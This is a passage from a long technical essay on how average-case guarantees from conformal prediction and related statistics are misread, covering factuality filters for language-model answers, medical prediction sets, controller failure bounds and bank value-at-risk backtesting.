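The filter removes all the false claims exactly when the highest confidence score among them is at or below 0.85. By the usual rank argument, this happens with probability 90% for a new prompt from the same population. The filtered answer therefore contains a false claim for at most 10% of prompts on average.

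Long answers have difficulty meeting this standard. If ten claims are each true with probability 99%, independently of each other, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%. The filter therefore has to delete a lot. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) includes an answer by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, about how often people need a shingles vaccine. At a 90% target, the filter deleted almost the whole answer.

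### Any false claim, or a share of them

A company can also limit the average share of false claims among the claims it keeps. The two guarantees sound alike but allow very different answers. Every answer in the table has ten claims after filtering.

| What the answers look like | Answers with any false claim | Average share of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in ten has one false claim | 10% | 1% |
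| One answer in ten is entirely false | 10% | 10% |
| Every answer has one false claim | 100% | 10% |

If at most 10% of answers contain a false claim, the average share of false claims per answer is also at most 10%, because that share is 0% for a correct answer and at most 100% for any other. The reverse doesn't hold, as the last row shows.

The average share of false claims is also harder to control, because deleting a true claim can increase it. If one of four claims is false and the filter deletes a true one, the share rises from 25% to 33%. Conformal risk control assumes this never happens, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the risk can exceed its limit by almost any amount. One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) is about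 losses of this type.

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, instead use Learn then Test to filter claims that models make about images, with 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. Testing each threshold at $\alpha = \delta = 0.10$ isn't enough with so many tests, and after the correction the limit on the average share of retained claims that are false is 17%. They describe this as equivalent to at least 83% of the retained claims being factual in expectation, but it is weaker, because an answer counts as having no false claims if the filter deletes everything in it. If the filter empties half of the answers, an average of 34% of the claims in the others can be false ($0.50 \times 0.34 = 17\%$).

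Deleting every claim satisfies both kinds of guarantee. As with other systems that abstain, the error rate among the answers people get can therefore be much higher than the stated rate.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, found a small effect of this kind. Their method draws 20 complete answers to a prompt, discards those whose claims have a low combined score, and returns one of the rest unedited or a refusal. In a test with biographies of 682 people, both this method and the claim filter met their targets, counting refusals and empty answers as correct. When the new method did answer, its answers contained more claims than the filter's but were slightly less likely to be entirely correct. For people the model had little information about, the method could reach the target only by refusing more often.

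### Topics with more errors than the target

With a single threshold, the error rate can differ from topic to topic, just as coverage differed between groups of patients. Cherian and colleagues showed this with biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 8,516 people who have Wikipedia pages. They counted a biography as wrong if more than three false claims remained after filtering, and grouped the people by how many views their Wikipedia pages had received in January 2023. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with page views. It was close to the target in every group when they let the threshold depend on the prompt, using the method that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès had developed for prediction sets. The adapted filter kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

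*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the stricter standard of no false claims. With an 80% target and a single threshold, 74% of the filtered biographies met this standard for the people with the fewest page views, and 85% did for those with the most.

Cherian and colleagues also tried varying the percentage along with the threshold. For each prompt, their method chooses a target low enough to keep about 70% of the claims in most cases, and reports that target to the user. For the vaccine question, the target was 63%, and the method kept nearly the whole answer. On medical questions, the reported figures ranged from 50% to 85% and agreed well with the measured rates. The operator can set up the method to guarantee that, among prompts on a given topic with a reported figure between 70% and 80%, between 70% and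 80% of the answers are free of false claims. This is much closer to what a user wants to know than a flat 90%, although it is still an average over a class of prompts.

Even this paper, which aims to correct the average guarantee, confuses the two readings in one sentence. The caption to the vaccine example describes both filtered answers as "guaranteed to include no false claims with the stated probability". For the answer filtered at 90%, the theorem gives that probability only for a random prompt. The main text says so clearly two paragraphs later, so this is a slip of wording, but a reader who looks only at the example would take the caption as a promise about one answer.

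### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

Several methods from 2026 are meant to even out these error rates. Noh and colleagues calibrate separately for each group of prompts and also change the score. Three language models rate every claim, and the method then sorts the claims by combined confidence and adds them until the product of their confidences falls below the threshold.

On a set of medical questions with an 80% target, the single-threshold filter gave correct answers for 84% of prompts with a low risk of false claims and 73% of those with a high risk. The new method gave correct answers for 79% and 80%, respectively, and kept 71% of all claims, compared with 6% before. Most of the increase in claims kept probably comes from the better confidence scores, since separate thresholds alone only shift filtering from one group to another.

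On questions written by experts in various fields, the single-threshold filter was correct for 91% of prompts whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%. The theorem guarantees at least 95% for the last target, so one of its assumptions must have failed. The cause may be how the filter was implemented. If many false claims tie for the highest possible confidence, a filter that keeps all claims at or above its threshold can never remove them.

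Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, adapt the threshold without knowing a prompt's topic. They turn the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network predicts from these numbers how strict the filter needs to be. An ordinary conformal step then corrects the result. They tested the method on 300 long answers in each of eight categories, with an 80% target. These are the results for Google's Gemma 3, averaged over 100 random splits:

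| Category | Correct answers, one threshold | Correct answers, adapted | Claims deleted, one threshold | Claims deleted, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 79% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 84% | 80% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
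| Movies | 88% | 80% | 85% | 81% |

The average distance from the target fell from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points for Gemma and from 3.6 to 0.9 for Mistral 7B. The number of claims kept per answer hardly changed, going from 4.6 to 4.8 for Gemma. With these confidence scores, both versions deleted about 81% of the true claims to provide an 80% guarantee.

The averages also make the method look steadier than it would be for an operator who calibrates once. In a single split, the adapted figure for a category typically differed from its average by 5 or 6 points. Much of this variation is noise from testing on only about 90 prompts per category, but the adapted thresholds also varied more than the single threshold.

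Rubashevskii and colleagues say they aim for "per-prompt conformal guarantees on factuality", but their theorem guarantees only that at least 80% of filtered answers are correct on average over prompts. They measured similar results across the eight topics they tested, but the theorem gives no guarantee for an individual prompt or for a topic outside those eight.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) covers a different guarantee, that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct answer. The user still has to find it. The method sets its threshold using an estimate of the prompt's difficulty. For school maths problems with a 95% target, it raised coverage in the worst group from 80% to 88% and cut the average set from 4.7 answers to 2.4. But showing only the top-ranked answer had already achieved 87%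 in the worst group, so the better comparison is between one answer and 2.4. For trivia questions with a 70% target, worst-group coverage rose from 49% to 63%. With an 80% target, worst-group coverage stayed at 65%, while overall coverage fell from 80% to 76%. A more cautious variant with larger sets raised worst-group coverage to 76%.

### Correct according to the labels

In all these percentages, an answer counts as correct if it is labeled correct. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains, Mohri and Hashimoto count a claim as true if the reference answer implies it. A true claim therefore counts as false if the reference doesn't imply it, and a false claim counts as true if the reference makes the same error.

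Human labels are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to label claims. For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check the claims in its own answers against reference answers, some of which also came from a language model. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o. Emmenegger and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and, for biographies, gave it the person's Wikipedia article.

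Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's labels with one human's for 372 claims about images and found 86% agreement. The disagreements may go in both directions, and the human may sometimes have been wrong. Still, even a few false claims accepted by the labeller can matter. If each filtered answer keeps five claims, and 2% of the kept claims are false but were accepted by the labeller, then up to 10% of answers contain an error that the calibration didn't count. A 90% guarantee allows errors in another 10%, so as many as 20% of answers could contain a false claim.

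A larger calibration set doesn't help if the labels are wrong in the same way throughout. The problem is worst when the scoring model gives high scores to the same false claims that the labelling model marks as true. The filter then keeps these claims, and an audit with the same labeller counts them as correct. Checking a random sample of kept claims against independent sources would reveal the errors, and it needs far fewer human labels than a full calibration set.

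### From one answer to a long session

The theorems apply to a single new prompt. Suppose a user asks a filtered assistant 20 questions in one session, and each answer has a 10% chance of containing a false claim. On average, two of the 20 answers will contain one. The chance that at least one does is 88% if the errors are independent, but it would be only 10% if all the errors fell in the same sessions, and it could be 100% if they were spread evenly across sessions. The guarantee for single answers is the same in all three cases.

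To guarantee that 90% of such sessions contain no false claims, an operator could lower the limit for each answer to $0.10/20 = 0.5\%$. That takes at least 199 calibration prompts, which is easy, but at a 99.5% target the filter would leave very little text. Even at 95%, the single-threshold filter kept only 1% of claims in the medical test by Noh and colleagues, and their own method kept 30%.

The error rate a user sees also depends on which questions they ask. With the single threshold for Gemma, someone who asks 20 questions about artworks would get about seven answers with a false claim, while the 80% target suggests four. Follow-up questions are also a problem because they depend on earlier answers and may be harder than the calibration prompts. When Noh and colleagues deliberately calibrated on easier questions and tested on harder ones, their method's share of correct answers fell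 below the 80% target, to between 65% and 77% depending on the group.

An operator could instead treat a whole session as one query and calibrate on labelled sessions, scoring each session by its most confident false claim. The 90% guarantee would then apply to sessions. However, people choose their next question after reading the filtered answer, so a stricter threshold can change the rest of the conversation. Sessions recorded under one threshold may therefore not be exchangeable with later sessions under another.

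## Published misreadings in medicine and control engineering

Even researchers who prove these guarantees sometimes describe them as promises about one case, as Bates and colleagues did when they told doctors what they could safely exclude. People who only use the methods are at least as likely to make this mistake. Nobody has counted how often they do, but trained researchers have answered surveys about the 95% confidence interval, which is closely related to the coverage guarantee.

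### What researchers believe about confidence intervals

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. It described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Respondents marked six statements as true or false, depending on whether each followed from this result. None of the statements did. The table shows how many people accepted each one, leaving out two researchers with incomplete or contradictory answers.

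| Statement (shortened) | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The true mean is 0 with less than 5% probability | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis of a zero mean is probably wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true mean is in this interval with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that it is in this interval | 49% | 50% | 55% |
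| In 95% of repetitions, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The correct reading, which was not among the options, is that 95% of the intervals from repeated experiments would contain the true mean. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six statements. Researchers who rated their knowledge of statistics highly did no better than the others.

Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would accept three of the six statements on average and reject all six 1.6% of the time. The researchers accepted 3.45 on average, and the first-year students, who had never studied the subject, accepted 3.51. Respondents also could not answer "I don't know". The survey therefore shows that few psychologists could tell that the statements were wrong, but many of them may have been guessing rather than acting on a firm belief.

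A larger survey has the same problem. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond psychology*, put four false statements about a confidence interval to 1,479 researchers and students in China, from many fields. Of these respondents, 93% accepted at least one statement, while answering by coin toss would give 94%. A more worrying result is that respondents were fairly sure of their answers, with average confidence above 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

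Two psychologists, Miller and Ulrich, objected that some of the statements in the first survey are true under other common meanings of "probability". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that the problem remains whatever word one uses. Suppose the professor's interval comes from ten people whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.21, and somebody then learns that the standard deviation in the whole population is 0.15. The sample was 1.4 times as spread out as the population, which made the interval unusually wide. Of all intervals from samples with this much spread, 99.8% contain the true mean. If the sample had been only 0.7 times as spread out as the population, 89% of such intervals would contain it.

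The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore belongs to one class with a rate of 95% and to another with a rate of 99.8%, which is the reference class problem again. Morey and colleagues add that the problem arises even when the population's standard deviation is unknown. For any cut-off on the sample's standard deviation, intervals from samples above it contain the true mean more than 95% of the time, and those from samples below it less than 95% of the time. Prediction sets showed a similar pattern in the example where single answers had 84% coverage and larger sets had 99%.

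The surveys apply to doctors and prediction sets only by analogy, one that Hullman and colleagues also draw. The analogy seems fair, because the fourth statement has an obvious counterpart, "This patient's diagnosis is in this set with 95% probability." The error may do more harm with prediction sets. Hoekstra and colleagues note that some confidence intervals coincide with the range to which a Bayesian, starting from a particular prior, would give a 95% probability. They don't accept this as an excuse, but it means that the wrong reading can lead to a sensible number. But when a clinic's ranges are usually wrong for patients under 25, 95% is far too high a probability for a patient the doctor can see is under 25.

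### A guarantee for each individual patient

The clearest example from medicine is *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine* by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023). They complain that developers judge AI tools by their accuracy over a whole population, which isn't a dependable basis for answering a patient who asks "Are you sure?" They propose conformal prediction, which they say turns population-level uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". In their example, a patient with a headache would get a shortlist of diagnoses "guaranteed to contain the patient's true diagnosis" at a confidence level that the doctor chooses, such as 95%.

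The same complaint applies to the remedy, because coverage is also an average. The shortlist depends on the patient's record, but the 95% is the same for everyone. Banerji and colleagues mention "some general assumptions", but they also say that the guarantee holds whatever the properties of the data. No useful method can promise 95% to each patient under that condition. Vovk proves this in his paper on conditional validity, which is one of the four papers that Banerji and colleagues cite for tools that give personalised measures of uncertainty.

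Two details of their description suggest the same misreading. They write that the method compares a new patient with a group of similar cases. Localised methods do this, but the standard method compares the patient with everyone in the calibration set. They also write that the shortlist will be long if the model is overconfident. This is true only if the model is overconfident about patients in general, because calibration then loosens the threshold for everyone. Suppose the threshold admits any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20, and the model gives migraine a probability of 0.97 for a patient who has a bleed in the brain. The model is overconfident about this patient, but the shortlist contains only migraine.

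Misreading the 95% could change whether a patient gets a scan. Suppose the shortlist includes the true cause for only half of the patients with a sudden, severe headache, who are too few to affect the average much. One of them gets the shortlist {migraine, tension headache}. A doctor who takes the 95% as this patient's own figure would put the chance of any other cause at 5% or less, and might send the patient home. If the doctor knew that the 95% was an average, they would first ask how often the tool is right about sudden headaches, and would order a scan if nobody knew.

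The sentence about the shortlist is true if "the patient" means a random patient, but the commentary's whole argument depends on a contrast between averages and individuals, and conformal prediction's guarantee holds on average. I therefore don't think the sentence can be excused as loose wording in a short article for doctors. Still, the commentary describes no tool in use and no patient who came to harm.

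Two of its authors, Harbron and MacArthur, later contributed to *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025), which again calls for rigorous "personalized assessments of uncertainty". That goal is compatible with the theorem, which does not rule out methods that make assumptions or that cover groups named in advance.

Similar wording appears in the title of a 2024 paper on multiple sclerosis by Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues, *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*. The title is weak evidence of a misreading, since "individualized" may mean only that different patients get different prediction sets.

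### Who can skip a biopsy

García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas (2023), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Approach for Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Therapy*, use prediction sets to decide which breast cancer patients need a biopsy. They predict which of three outcomes will follow treatment given before surgery: no cancer left, early-stage cancer left, or advanced cancer left. A first model uses only MRI scans. If its prediction set contains a single outcome, that is the final prediction. Otherwise the patient has a biopsy, and a second model uses both the biopsy results and the scans.

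García-Galindo and colleagues write that standard models provide no "reliable levels of individual uncertainty" and that conformal prediction does. Hullman and colleagues cite this paper as a misreading, alongside the commentary by Banerji and colleagues. The wording is milder here, but the plan relies directly on the sets with one outcome, where coverage can be lower than average. The table shows García-Galindo and colleagues' own measurements of this for a 90% target, with two nonconformity scores. The first score is one minus the candidate outcome's probability, and the second compares that probability with that of the most probable other outcome.

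| Model and score | Coverage, all patients | Patients with one outcome in the set | Coverage among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, first score | 91.1% | 7.6% | 87.3% |
| Random forest, first score | 88.0% | 5.2% | 82.0% |
| Gradient boosting, first score | 88.9% | 4.2% | 86.6% |
| Logistic regression, second score | 82.2% | 17.5% | 82.8% |
| Random forest, second score | 88.8% | 12.6% | 85.4% |
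| Gradient boosting, second score | 91.0% | 12.1% | 90.1% |

In five of the six rows, coverage was lower among the patients who would skip the biopsy. With an 80% target, it was lower in all six. The gaps are small, and the study had only 240 patients. It tested on about 72 at a time, so only 3 to 13 patients per test had a prediction set with one outcome. The six rows also share the same patients. The direction of the gap is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

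Suppose a hospital will accept wrong predictions for 10% of the patients who skip the biopsy. If it read the 90% coverage guarantee as applying to each patient, it would use the random forest with the first score without recalibrating. But the measured error rate among these patients was 18%, so a hospital that read the guarantee correctly would have to recalibrate for them, for example with Jin and Ren's method for selected queries.

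A biopsy would not obviously have led to better predictions for these patients, so it doesn't follow that they should have had one. With the biopsy results, the second-stage models were right for only 52–54% of all test patients, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the one for patients who skip the biopsy, who are probably easier to predict. The correct reading mainly changes how strict the cut-off should be and what the doctor tells the patient about the MRI result. The study used records from 2000 to 2014, so no patient missed a biopsy because of it.

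### Hullman's four misconceptions

Jessica Hullman's (2024) blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* lists four misconceptions from papers that apply conformal prediction to medicine. The first is that the method provides individualised uncertainty, and her example is the commentary by Banerji and colleagues.

The second misreading concerns the nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. Some papers describe it as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect that the patients have changed since calibration. But if somebody gives the skin classifier a photograph of a carpet, and the model assigns eczema a probability of 0.97, eczema gets a score of 0.03 and the set is {eczema}. A hospital that wants to be warned about a new scanner or a new group of patients needs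 a separate check.

The third misconception is that newer methods keep their coverage when the data shift, without further assumptions. Hullman replies that even the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which seems to assume the least, requires the user to choose a class of functions that includes those shifts. A hospital that wants to use a tool on a new population therefore has to specify in advance how the population may differ, or label new cases.

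The fourth misreading is the opposite error: that conformal methods can provide only marginal coverage. Hullman found it in sceptical papers that reject conformal prediction altogether because its simple split version is unreliable for subgroups or after a distribution shift. But some conformal methods calibrate separately for each diagnosis or for groups named in advance. A hospital that believed the sceptics would turn the tool down, when it could have asked the supplier for a coverage guarantee for patients under 25.

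The post lists kinds of error but names a paper as an example only for the first. It is good evidence that an expert reader keeps meeting these errors, but it can't show how common they are.

In a more careful reading, one commenter on the post suggested that a set with two answers does express uncertainty about an individual, in the sense that the model can't classify this person at the desired level of accuracy, though it doesn't quantify that uncertainty. Hullman accepted this, as long as nobody takes it to mean that we know the true probability for this person. Hullman thinks people confuse using a patient's features to build the set with having a guarantee for patients with those features.

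Another reader, who predicts the cost of health insurance claims, reported very good coverage over long periods, even during the Covid pandemic. This is only an anecdote, but the average is the right figure for this use, because someone who forecasts claims in large batches cares about the error rate over the whole batch. The same reader asked why an individual patient should care about that rate.

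### How often does the controller fail?

Engineers who design controllers for vehicles and robots want to know the probability that a system fails, for example that a car starting from a random position ends in a collision. They usually estimate this by simulating many runs and counting the failures. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that three papers on this problem misread a guarantee about prediction sets as a bound on the failure probability.

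Their main example has only two calibration runs. A run scores 0 if it is safe and 1 if it fails, and the method predicts a set of possible outcomes for the next run. With a miscoverage level of at least 2/3 but below 1, the threshold is the smaller of the two scores. The predicted set is therefore {safe, failure} if both calibration runs fail and {safe} otherwise.

Under Vovk's two-parameter guarantee, the set in this case has coverage of at least $1-E$ for at least a fraction $E^2$ of calibration samples. If $E = 0.9$, at least 81% of samples must lead to a set with coverage of at least 10%. Suppose the system's true failure rate is 95%.

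| Calibration runs | Probability | Prediction set | Coverage for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0.25% | {safe} | 5% |
| One safe, one failure | 9.5% | {safe} | 5% |
| Both failures | 90.25% | {safe, failure} | 100% |

The guarantee holds, since 90.25% is more than 81%, but only because of the last row, where the set includes both outcomes and is certain to be right. Now suppose an engineer sees one safe run and one failure. The system's failure probability is 95%, but the set is {safe}. The engineer might conclude, with 81% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 90%. That conclusion is false every time the method predicts {safe} for this system.

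Coppola and Mazo are right that the 81% doesn't apply to the particular set on the screen. Their further claim, that this kind of conformal guarantee can't provide a valid confidence interval for the failure probability at all, seems too strong. An engineer could always report "at most 90%" when the set is {safe} and "at most 100%" when it is {safe, failure}. The report is wrong only if the set is {safe} and the true failure probability is above 90%, which is exactly when the set's coverage is below 10%. By Vovk's guarantee, this happens in at most 19% of samples, so the rule gives a valid, though crude, 81% confidence interval.

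A binomial confidence interval answers the engineer's question more directly. The unknown quantity is a single fixed number, the failure probability, and there is no need to predict the outcome of the next run. If $k$ of $N$ independent runs fail, with $k$ below $N$, the upper limit $E$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} E^i (1-E)^{N-i} = \delta,$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. Any failure probability above $E$ would produce so few failures less than a share $\delta$ of the time. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit, after the authors of a 1934 paper. With two runs and 81% confidence, it is 56% after no failures, 90% after one and 100% after two. The crude rule gives the same limits after one or two failures, but it wastes the good news when both runs are safe.

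### A faulty proof of a correct number

The first paper Coppola and Mazo criticise is Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). It tests neural networks that mark which starting positions are safe, for three cars that must avoid each other and for a rocket that has to land. In the car example, Lin and Bansal simulated 3,684,118 starts from the region the network marked as safe, and 731 failed.

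Lin and Bansal's proof sets the miscoverage level to $(k+1)/(N+1)$, which they can compute only after counting the failures. Vovk's theorem requires the user to fix this level beforehand, so Coppola and Mazo are right that the proof doesn't work. But Lin and Bansal still arrive at the binomial inequality above. For the cars, it gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of starts in the region are safe, the same figure as a direct binomial calculation. An engineer who accepted the region on that basis would make the same decision after correcting the proof, so the error has no practical effect here.

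It is less convincing for two other statements in the paper. One is that the safe share of the region follows a Beta distribution. For a given region and controller, that share is a fixed number, because the boundary between a safe run and a collision does not change with the sample. The Beta distribution describes the coverage of a threshold that does change from one sample to the next.

Lin and Bansal then use the mean of this distribution to derive that the probability of a safe run is at least $(N-k)/(N+1)$. This is correct when the right-hand side is averaged over many repeated tests, but any one test can give too high a figure. After 100 runs without a failure, the formula gives 99.0%. A controller that fails 2% of the time would pass such a test 13% of the time. The binomial interval gives a lower bound of only 97.0%, with 95% confidence. An engineer who needs 99% safety would approve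 the controller based on the first figure, but would ask for more runs based on the second, 299 in total if none fails. Lin and Bansal use the stricter two-parameter bound for their case studies, so this error doesn't affect those results.

They also mix up the two percentages in a caption, which reads "99.979% confidence" when the confidence is 90% and the safe share is 99.979%. This looks like a slip, but a reader who copied it into a safety report would greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

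The second paper, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023), bounds several measures of a robot's performance from simulated runs, including the probability of failure. Vincent and colleagues describe their failure bound as analogous to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. Coppola and Mazo say their example disproves the connection between this interval and the conformal guarantee, but it shows only that one can't apply the confidence level to a set after seeing it. If the failure bound uses the Clopper–Pearson formula, it is valid however one derives it, and no decision based on it would change.

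Coppola and Mazo say that the third paper, by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), relies on Lin and Bansal's framework. The same distinction between the proof and the final inequality should therefore apply to it. None of the criticised authors seems to have published a reply or a correction, although a later paper on another subject could contain one.

A correct binomial bound can still be open to the misreading that doctors face, because it averages over starting positions. Lin and Bansal's model of the cars is deterministic once a run has begun, so the 731 starts that led to a collision under the learned controller would do so every time. Lin and Bansal suspect that safety is hardest to predict when the third car is between the other two. If that is right, the failure rate from those positions could be far above the average of about 0.02%, and an engineer who wants to allow them should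 sample them separately.

The bound also applies only to simulated runs. Vincent and colleagues state that their basic guarantee assumes a simulator that matches the real system exactly, and they give wider bounds for when it doesn't. The cars and the rocket existed only in simulation, so the flawed proof put nobody at risk. The flaw would matter more if an engineer reused the argument with a formula that didn't happen to agree with the binomial one.

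## Average guarantees misread in bank regulation and pulse oximetry

Lin and Bansal's cars were simulated, but regulators have also relied on average figures for real banks and medical devices. Since the 1990s, large banks have reported a daily loss limit with a stated failure rate. Makers of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, obtain US clearance with a single average error. Neither figure comes from conformal prediction. In both cases, the average could look acceptable even when the loss limits' failures were concentrated in financial crises and the oximeters' failures among patients with dark skin.

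### A loss limit for each day

A bank's one-day 99% value at risk (VaR) is the trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Write $L_{t+1}$ for tomorrow's loss and $\Omega_t$ for everything the bank knows today. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, define VaR, in effect, by

$$P\{L_{t+1} > \text{VaR}_{t+1} \mid \Omega_t\} = 0.01.$$

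A bank's one-day 99% value-at-risk is the trading loss that it estimates has a 1% probability of being exceeded tomorrow. Banks use this estimate to manage their trading risk, and supervisors use it to decide how much capital a bank must hold. But one day's result can't confirm or refute a 1% probability, so supervisors check an average over many days.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced this check in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Once a quarter, each bank counts its exceptions, the days among the last 250 on which its loss exceeded its VaR. An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions on average. The required capital was a multiple of VaR, and a bank with too many exceptions had to use a multiplier above the usual 3. The last three columns show how likely each zone is for models with different true coverage,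 assuming exceptions on different days are independent.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier | 99% coverage | 98% coverage | 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 0 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 0.40–0.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The committee used three zones because no single cut-off would catch most bad models without penalizing many good ones. The additions are meant to bring a bank back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of 98%, and with normally distributed results, a 99% limit is about 1.14 times as large as a 98% limit. Multiplying 3 by 1.14 adds about 0.40.

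The Basel Committee called independence between days the primary assumption of the test. Suppose instead that a bank's losses never exceed its VaR on 230 calm days but have a 12.5% chance of exceeding it on each of 20 crisis days. The bank still averages 2.5 exceptions, and it is in the green zone 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than a bank with a 1% chance every day. A regulator therefore can't tell from the count whether the risk is 1% every day or one in eight on crisis days.

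### Christoffersen's test for clustering

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most researchers tested only for correct unconditional coverage, even when the size of forecast errors clearly changed over time. Let $I_t$ be 1 if day $t$ is an exception and 0 otherwise. Unconditional coverage requires only that exceptions make up 1% of days in the long run, while conditional coverage requires a 1% chance on every day given what was known the day before:

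$$P\{I_{t+1}=1\} = 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\{I_{t+1}=1 \mid \Omega_t\} = 0.01 \ \text{ for every } t.$$

If the second condition holds, an exception today says nothing about tomorrow. Christoffersen's test for this compares two rates, the share $\hat q_{01}$ of exceptions among days that follow a normal day and the share $\hat q_{11}$ among days that follow an exception. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times that a day of type $i$ precedes a day of type $j$, and let $\hat q$ be the share of exceptions among all these following days. The test statistic is

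$$LR_{\text{ind}} = -2\ln\frac{(1-\hat q)^{\,n_{00}+n_{10}}\;\hat q^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}{(1-\hat q_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\hat q_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\hat q_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\hat q_{11}^{\,n_{11}}}.$$

If exceptions are independent, the independence test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples. Adding a similar statistic for the overall exception rate gives a joint test of conditional coverage.

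Four exceptions in 250 days put a bank in the green zone. If they fall on four consecutive days in the middle of the year, $LR_{\text{ind}}$ is 23.5, and the test rejects independence. The statistic is 0.13 if they are months apart, but also if they fall on a Monday, Wednesday, Friday and the following Tuesday, because the test compares each day only with the day before. A later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier avoids this limitation by using the number of days between exceptions.

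### Exceptions in two crises

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained the daily results and VaRs of six large US banks. For most banks the data ran from January 1998 to March 2000, which included the Russian debt default in August 1998 and the near-collapse of a large hedge fund the next month.

| Bank | Days | Exceptions | Of these, August–October 1998 | p-value for independence |
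|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 581 | 6 | 5 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 585 | 3 | 3 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 573 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 746 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 586 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 |

Across all six banks, exceptions occurred on 0.44% of days, less than half the permitted 1%. The rate was 3.6% in the three months of crisis and 0.06% on all other days. Five of the banks had at most three exceptions in more than two years, so they could not have left the green zone. Bank 2's rate was the closest to the permitted one, at almost exactly 1%, but five of its six exceptions came within 64 trading days. Those five would have put it in the yellow zone, so the Basel count can detect some clusters.

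Christoffersen's test rejects independence for banks 2 and 3 but not for bank 1, although all three of bank 1's exceptions came in the crisis. If the three had fallen on random days, the chance of them all landing in the crisis would have been about 0.1%. They were evidently not on consecutive days, so the test did not detect the clustering.

The count also doesn't measure the size of a loss. At bank 6, losses on the three exception days exceeded VaR by an average of 5.8 standard deviations of the bank's daily results.

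Berkowitz and O'Brien partly blame the rules for how slowly the banks' limits reacted. Supervisors required VaR to reflect at least a year of market volatility, which prevented a quick response to a crisis. In August to October 1998, a simple statistical model that forecasts volatility from a bank's own recent results would have raised the VaRs of four of the five banks with exceptions by 80–250%. The banks' actual VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. The simple model's 43 exceptions over the whole period were close to the permitted 1%, but 20 of them still came in those three months.

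The same pattern appeared again ten years later on a larger scale. O'Brien and Szerszen studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates statistically compatible with 1%, but tests strongly rejected independence of exceptions for every bank. Before June 2007, no bank had exceptions on more than 0.3% of days. During the crisis, the rates were 2.7%, 3.4%, 4.0%, 5.1% and 10.0%.

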